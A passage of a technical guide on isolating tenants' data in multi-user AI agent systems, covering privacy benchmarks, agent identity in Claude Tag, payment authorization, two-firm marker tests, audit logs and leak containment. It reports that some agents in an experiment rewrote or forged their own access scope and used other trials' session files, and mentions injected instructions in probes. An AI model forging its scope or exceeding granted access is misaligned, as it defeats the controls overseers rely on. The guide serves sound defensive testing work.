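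Separate instances achieve much less if the models decide what to send. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 265 workplace scenarios. In each, one user has to make a decision, such as whether a patient can leave hospital, and colleagues hold some of the necessary facts. Every scenario can be solved without revealing anything inappropriate, and nobody attacks the system. The paper compares one agent that holds everyone's data with two systems that give each user an agent. The table shows averages over eight models, all with a strong instruction to protect privacy.

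| System | Inappropriate facts used or sent | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Necessary facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 37% | 100% by definition | 96% | 72% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26% | 15% | 70% | 49% |
| One agent per user, direct messages | 19% | 16% | 57% | 53% |

The leak rates count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be somewhat lower. Dividing the data reduced leaks, but Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents sharing less information overall. Depending on the model and the system, 80% to 100% of runs either leaked something or missed a necessary fact.

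Leaks also moved from messages to memory. When agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol got both private and shared memory, they gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the necessary facts. They also sent fewer messages, and those messages contained fewer inappropriate facts. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, mainly through the memory. A test of final answers alone would have missed this increase.

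Models were good at withholding facts unrelated to the task. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of these, but it passed on 43% of facts that merely looked relevant and 36% of private details attached to a useful fact. For example, a colleague may need to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. A broker can reduce this problem by accepting fixed fields, such as a start and end time, instead of free text.

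Filtering the output afterwards worked less well. Two filters cut the single agent's use of inappropriate facts from 25% to about 6%, but they also reduced the share of necessary facts it gathered from 97% to 75–78%.

### What Harness-MU's controls changed

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, put most of the control outside the model. Ordinary code first records what each user may see. A model then plans how to respond to each person, and a separate worker writes each reply without seeing the other users' conversations. Finally, a checker written in ordinary code replaces any reply that contains a protected string its recipient may not see. On Muses-Bench's access-control task, the scores changed as follows:

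| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 |

The rise in utility is the more convincing result, because a worker that deals with one authorised person has less reason to refuse requests than an agent that is also responding to an impostor.

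The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the checker and the scoring method both search for the same strings. A reply that described a secret salary of 89,500 as "just under ninety thousand" would pass both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks could get past the checker. Before the checker ran, DeepSeek's workers scored 93.2 for privacy, hardly better than the original agent's 92.6. This suggests that workers for unauthorised users still had the secret in their context. Keeping the secret out of that context would be safer than searching the reply for it.

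With DeepSeek, the system made about 51 model calls per scenario instead of 6 and used five times as many tokens. It still finished sooner, in 131 seconds instead of 148, because the workers ran in parallel. The tests covered only replies, so they don't show whether the controls would prevent an unauthorised payment.

### An agent with its own account

A team can also give the agent its own account and grant it access as they would a new colleague. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Slack in June 2026, works this way. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that having an agent act as the user fails when several people direct the agent, or when a task continues after the person who started it has logged off.

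An administrator decides which tools and data Claude can reach in each channel. Each private channel has its own identity and memory, while all public channels in a workspace share one identity and memory. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, what Claude can do in a channel never depends on who asks. In a direct message, Claude uses the account of the person messaging it instead of a channel identity.

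This prevents the leak from the chief financial officer's account, because the agent never uses her permissions in the channel. But it lets channel members read things through the agent that they can't open themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that someone without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow that. Controlling access to the repository therefore includes controlling who joins the channel. By default, anyone in the connected workspace can call on Claude in a channel, though the organisation's owner can restrict this to certain members.

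The separation also depends on how an administrator sets up the account. Tenable reports that for services such as Google Drive, the agent reuses the credential of the administrator who made the connection. If that administrator signed in with an everyday account, the agent might be able to reach that person's files. That would contradict Anthropic's statement that a shared channel can never give access to someone's private documents because the agent uses no personal credentials. An administrator can avoid this risk by first creating a dedicated account and giving it access to only the folders the channel needs.

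Administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see, which is a manual version of the intersection, but they would have to adjust the limit whenever membership or permissions change. Anthropic also plans an optional check that would allow an action only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions permit it.

In the warehouse channel, Dana could share a folder of repair invoices with the agent's account instead of asking an administrator. Omar could then ask the agent about any invoice in it. The service should therefore require permission to share firm 217's documents with outsiders, not just to read them.

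### Who authorises an action

Limiting the agent to permissions that everyone present shares is the right rule for reading but too strict for actions. Dana could never have the agent pay a bill while Omar, who isn't allowed to pay bills, was in the channel. The person who asks should have the right to the action, and everyone who sees the reply should have the right to the information in it. Keycard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* makes the same distinction between fetching an answer and deciding who may see it. Keycard's reference design controls the fetch, but its check on the audience is unfinished.

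Suppose the bookkeeping service now also lets the agent pay bills. Dana may pay them for firm 217, and Omar may not.

| Request in the channel | Requester may do it | Everyone may see the result | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks to pay firm 217's share of the rent | Yes | Yes | Pays after she confirms |
| Omar asks to pay firm 217's share of the rent | No | Yes | Asks Dana whether to pay |
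| Dana asks for firm 217's overdue invoices | Yes | No | Answers her privately |

Dana needs to confirm the payment even though she asked for it, because other people's messages can change its details. Omar, or someone using his account, could have posted a false bank account number for the landlord an hour earlier. The application should show her the payee, account number and amount on a screen that the model doesn't write, and her approval should cover only that payment. Anthropic plans similar one-off approvals for Claude Tag.

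Seniority doesn't determine what a user is allowed to do. The managing director of Omar's firm may outrank everyone in the channel and still have no right to spend firm 217's money. Rank can decide between two instructions that are both permitted, but models apply it imperfectly. In another Muses-Bench task, the agent had to follow whichever user had more authority. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94% of the requirements when requests agreed and 87% when they conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse when job titles contradicted the stated order of authority. Fan and colleagues' system, which fixes the order outside the model and checks each reply, raised DeepSeek's accuracy on conflicting requests from 87% to 97%.

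Giving each task one named requester also helps. When a single organiser spoke for all the participants in Muses-Bench's meeting task, the four models tested found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often.

### What each design costs in usefulness

The set of passages that every member can read shrinks as the group grows. If each member could read a random 80% of a firm's 50,000 passages, five people would have about 16,400 in common and ten would have about 5,400. Real permissions follow job roles, so colleagues usually share more than that, but adding one outside guest can still leave the group with almost nothing in common.

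| Design | Who decides what the group sees | Likely leak | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of permissions | Existing access rules | Old messages, or a member the system misidentifies | One guest can remove most documents |
| Private instances with a broker | The person who holds each item | Someone approves too much | Delays, extra model calls and facts that nobody sends |
| The agent's own account | An administrator, or a member with the right to share | A new member can query everything the account reaches | Personal and restricted files stay out of the channel |

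For the warehouse channel, the intersection is a good default because most questions will be about the lease and the insurance. The broker can handle the occasional invoice, since asking Dana takes a few seconds and the figure matters. Giving the agent its own account makes more sense in a channel of colleagues with nearly identical permissions, or for a monthly rent reminder that should continue after Dana stops working for firm 217.

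## Testing that users are kept apart

A test that signs in as Dana, creates an invoice and reads it back will pass even if the service has no permission checks, because the invoice is hers. A test for leaks between firms must involve at least two firms. AI in Testing Daily's *Dual-Tenant Verification and 404 Anti-Enumeration Oracles in AI-Generated APIs* (2026) warns that AI coding assistants routinely write single-user tests like the one above for code that looks up records by ID alone.

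### Two firms with marker records

Suppose the developers create two artificial firms, 901 and 902. Each has its own user, and a third user works for both, as Dana does for her clients. The developers then plant marker records, which contain random strings that appear nowhere else. Firm 901's invoices, notes, documents and files each get a different marker, so a marker that turns up in the wrong place shows which store it came from. An agent can also leak data through a total without repeating a marker, so one of firm 901's invoices should have an unusual amount, such as €7,318,402.16. If firm 902's total is too high by exactly that much, the query included that invoice.

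A test of the invoice tools might look like this:

```python
def test_invoice_stays_in_its_firm():
    marker = "MARK-901-INV-8c1f4e"
    invoice = user_901.create_invoice(supplier=marker)
    before = database.read(invoice.id)

    assert marker in user_901.get(invoice.id).text
    for action in (user_902.get, user_902.edit, user_902.delete):
        reply = action(invoice.id)
        assert reply.status == 404
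        assert marker not in reply.text
    assert database.read(invoice.id) == before
```

The first assertion is a control, because without it the test would pass even if the service returned nothing to anyone. Status 404 means "not found", whereas 403, "forbidden", would let a stranger know that the invoice exists. The last line catches code that changes a record and then returns an error.

The same two firms can test the other routes:

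| Part | Probe from firm 902's session | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Call each tool with firm 901's record IDs | Not found |
| Joined tables | List a 902 invoice linked to a supplier that 901 created | The invoice, without 901's contact details |
| Retrieval index | Search for the exact text of 901's planted passage | Only passages 902 may read |
| Semantic cache | Repeat a question that 901 has just asked | 902's own answer |
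| Prefix cache | Send a long random text that 901 has just sent | No cached tokens |
| Memory | Ask about the subject of a 901 note, after the job that merges notes has run | Nothing from 901's note |
| Exports | Download everything and search the file for markers | Only 902's markers |

The developers have to link the two test firms' records deliberately, because new test firms share no data and a faulty join would have nothing to leak. Exports deserve particular attention because AI-generated export code often uses an administrator's key, which bypasses row-level security, according to AI in Testing Daily.

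The third user, who is allowed to see both firms, tests whether a session is limited to one firm. While working on firm 901, this user requests firm 902's marker. The request should fail.

### Reused connections, revoked rights and missing scope

Some leaks appear only when requests follow each other or overlap. To test for them, developers can limit the connection pool to one connection, run a request for firm 901, then run one for firm 902 while skipping the step that sets its scope. The second request should return an error or no rows. Developers should also run many requests from both firms at once and cancel some before the replies arrive, since cancelled requests caused the ChatGPT leak.

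To test revocation, an administrator removes the third user from firm 901 while a session is open. A tester then tries the open session, an old session ID, a scheduled job, a cached answer and a saved note, and records how long each keeps working. If tokens last five minutes, anything that still works after six minutes is a fault. Golding's *Testing SaaS Solutions on AWS* also recommends testing suspended tenants and the management roles used by the provider's staff.

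A missing or malformed scope should never return data. Baig and colleagues tested an empty scope and one that was not valid JSON, and both returned no rows. They also altered users' group claims in seven ways. The parser rejected six, and in the seventh it skipped a group that named no tenant and kept the valid group beside it. None of the changes widened anyone's access.

Two of their other checks could pass without proving much. In one, a scope that mixed a valid tenant with junk returned no rows, but the test user had no rows for that tenant anyway. An earlier check recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned, so it could never fail. A good way to catch such tests is to remove the tenant filter in a test environment and confirm that the suite fails.

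### Judging leaks by what the server returned

An agent's answer is poor evidence of what was in its context. The agent may have another firm's invoice there and leave it out of the answer, or it may invent a figure that looks like a leak. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a test in which each tenant had its own confidential documents, such as salary records, and no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data. But it describes the outcome in terms of the models' responses, which were refusals, deflections or answers that followed policy. A model with another tenant's salary records in its context could have responded the same way. Arceo and Narsing used a better measure, counting a leak whenever a search returned at least one forbidden passage, whatever the model did with it.

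A test can also fail to show that a tool exposes other users' data if the model never requests that data. In the 373-trial experiment on hotel data, GPT-5.6 never requested the second hotel's figures, although the tool would have returned them. A test that used only that model would have recorded no leaks.

Most probes should therefore call the tools, indexes and caches directly from a script, without a model. These tests are repeatable and take little compute. A smaller set should go through the agent, because an agent may find a route that the developers did not consider. In that experiment, for example, some agents used a command line to rewrite their scope. Both kinds of test should search the returned data and the server's records for markers.

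### What an audit record must hold

Suppose a log entry states only that Dana's token called `list_invoices` at 9:01. It doesn't show which firm's invoices came back, or whether Dana or her agent made the call. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that leaving a single field out of every record can make it impossible to decide whether a system followed a rule, however many events it logged. A more useful entry would be:

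```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:01:12Z",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent_instance": "agent-instance-52",
  "connection_from": "microvm-8841",
  "token_id": "t-90c1",
  "scope_issued": ["217"],
  "scope_in_force": ["217"],
  "tool": "list_invoices",
  "arguments": {"status": "overdue"},
  "tables": ["invoices", "suppliers"],
  "filter": "firm_id = 217 on both tables",
  "rows": ["inv-3301", "inv-3318"],
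  "firms_returned": ["217"],
  "decision": "allowed"
}
```

For a document search, the entry would list document IDs instead of tables. If one agent calls another, the entry also needs the whole chain of users and agents behind the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a service should trace every call to a verified chain of this kind, not just to the credential sent with it. *SARC* (2026) similarly requires each entry to identify the person, the agent that planned the action, the program that carried it out, the tool and the authorization.

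The service should log refused calls too. If the agent's first request is refused and a second version succeeds, the log entry for the second looks harmless without the first.

The log also needs protection, since an attacker who can edit it can erase the evidence. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels: none, records that nobody can delete or reorder, records linked by hashes, and signed records. Changing one entry in a hash-linked log breaks every later link, but someone who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes unless a copy of the latest one is stored elsewhere. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

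A detailed log can leak users' data. Recording row IDs instead of invoice text and token IDs instead of tokens reduces the risk. The two-tenant test should include any page where customers can view their logs.

### How a log can blame the wrong user

If a delegated token names both Dana and her agent, readers of the log can tell Dana's actions from her agent's, but only while the token stays with the right agent. If Omar's agent makes a request with Dana's token, and the user and agent in the log entry are copied from the token, the log will show Omar's request as Dana's.

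In an experiment by Baig and colleagues, some agents called the tool server with a session file from a neighbouring trial. The server took the trial's name from the file, so it recorded those calls under the neighbouring trial. As a result, one Claude trial appeared to have obeyed injected instructions, although another trial's agent had made the call. Each trial ran only once and lasted a few minutes, so the researchers were able to identify the misattributed entries by their timestamps.

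In the example entry, `connection_from` guards against this error. The credential proxy or the network supplies its value, so a stolen token cannot change it. If Dana's token arrives from Omar's microVM, `connection_from` will not match the user identified by the token.

The scope fields help detect agents that have forged their scope. Baig and colleagues' first detector looked for agents using a different session file from the one they had received. It found only 5 of the 12 agents that had forged their scope, because the other 7 had edited their original file. Comparing the scope in force at each call with the correct scope found all 12. This comparison works only if the service keeps its record of the issued scope where the agent cannot change it.

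### What 300 clean probes prove

If each probe has a probability \(p\) of revealing a leak, the chance that \(n\) independent probes all come back clean is \((1-p)^n\). Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* quotes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons.

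| Clean probes | Leak rate still possible at 95% confidence | Leaks in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Arceo and Narsing's filtered search passed 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 with injected text, which correspond to the first two rows. The probe results alone are still consistent with failure rates of 1% and 3.3%, respectively. The true rate may well be zero, but showing by probes alone that it is below one in a million would take three million probes.

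The rule assumes that the probes are independent and resemble real requests. Sending one request 300 times to code that always behaves the same way counts as one probe. If 300 probes are spread evenly over 30 tools, each tool gets only ten, and the bound for any one tool is about 26% by the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for samples this small. A malicious user also chooses requests that are likely to succeed, so a low average rate gives little protection against them.

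*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads a result of zero should ask how thorough the search was. If the marker check detects only 80% of leaks, perhaps because some tools reformat the text, 300 clean probes are consistent with a leak rate of up to 1.25% instead of 1%.

### Checks on structure

Other checks examine how the system is built, so their results do not depend on a sample of requests. Baig and colleagues analysed the source code of their tool server and found that its tools read the database only through the module that adds the tenant filter. If that is true and the module is correct, no wording of a request can produce an unfiltered query.

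They also compare the module's description of the database with the actual database on every test run. Before they added this check, three settings were wrong. One marked a table as having no deleted records to hide, so queries returned deleted rows.

In PostgreSQL, a short query can list every table that has a firm number but no row-level security:

```sql
SELECT c.relname
FROM pg_class c
JOIN pg_attribute a ON a.attrelid = c.oid
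WHERE a.attname = 'firm_id'
  AND c.relkind IN ('r', 'p')
  AND NOT c.relrowsecurity;
```

The query should return no rows. It would miss a shared supplier register that has no `firm_id` column, or a policy with the wrong condition.

Structural checks depend on assumptions about the running system. Analysing the code proves nothing about a different version in production, a plug-in loaded later, or a reporting program with its own database password. Baig and colleagues also assume that the sign-in system grants each user the right tenants, that nothing changes the scope after the server sets it, and that one user's connection never serves another user.

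Probes can test these assumptions in the running system, but only for the cases they cover. If a probe finds a marker after the code analysis has passed, one of the assumptions is false. A service needs both probes and structural checks such as code analysis, and should rely mainly on the structural checks for leaks too rare to find by sampling. For example, 300 probes would have a 99.7% chance of missing a fault that affects one request in 100,000.

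### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Probes through the agent, including injected text |
| New or changed tool | Code analysis, and every cross-firm call to that tool |
| Database schema | Schema checks, joined tables and exports |
| Search index or embedding model | Marker searches, including searches by a very small firm |
| Sign-in or token settings | Malformed scope, revoked rights and management roles |
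| Model server, cache or connection library | Overlapping and cancelled requests, very long prompts and cache probes |

The direct probes and structural checks take little time, so developers can run them before every release and block the release if one fails. Tests through the agent take longer, but developers should run them on every new model version because the models differed so much in the hotel trials. Golding gives the example of a team that adds a storage resource and forgets its access policy. A fixed list of tests would miss that resource, so the suite should build its list of tools and stores from the live configuration and fail if any tool or store has no test.

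### Detecting a leak in service

The two test firms can stay in the production system, where software can scan tool results and answers for their markers. A marker that appears outside its own firm almost certainly indicates a leak. But the scan would miss most leaks, because if each leak exposed a random one of the 402 firms, only about 0.5% of leaks would expose either test firm.

A broader check compares `firms_returned` with `scope_issued` on every call, before the data reaches the agent. It covers all 400 real firms, provided each row has the right firm number. It would miss unlabelled rows and a session that the server attached to the wrong user from the start.

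Monitoring from outside the application is less precise. Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026), in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, built a monitor that infers who may access which record from web traffic alone. On 64,400 artificial requests, it caught every unauthorised one but also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate ones. The bookkeeping service has its own permission records, so it doesn't need to infer permissions from traffic. Monitoring for unusual behaviour is still useful against stolen credentials, for example when an agent that normally reads 20 invoices reads 20,000.

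Outsiders may notice a leak first. In March 2026, UpGuard found a private equity firm's tool server open to the internet, with access to 8,385 database tables. *Shared Context* (Pollock, 2026) reports that UpGuard notified the firm on a Friday, found the data still exposed on Monday, and wrote to two employees' personal addresses. The data became inaccessible later that day. The firm might have closed the server sooner if it had published a security contact that someone checked at weekends.

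### Containing a leak

If a check finds firm 218's invoices in Dana's session for firm 217, the service could respond in this order:

1. Switch off the tool, index or cache that returned them, for all users, since the same fault may affect other firms.
2. Revoke the affected tokens, and stop the agent instances, scheduled jobs and calls still in progress.
3. Save the logs and a protected copy of the affected data before anything expires.
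4. Search for copies in contexts, memory notes, cached answers, temporary files and other agents' sessions, and remove them from use.
5. Use the log to list every firm whose data came back in the wrong session, and notify them.
6. Write a test that reproduces the leak, fix the fault, and restore the route only when the test passes.

Revoking a token may not stop everything that began with it. Surapani and colleagues list agents further down the chain, cached data and pending calls as unsolved problems for revocation. The task ID that follows a request from agent to agent can help if the service also attaches it to every note and file the task produces, because one search then finds them all. Developers can rehearse the response by leaking a marker from firm 901 to firm 902 in a test environment, then timing how long it takes to find and remove every copy.
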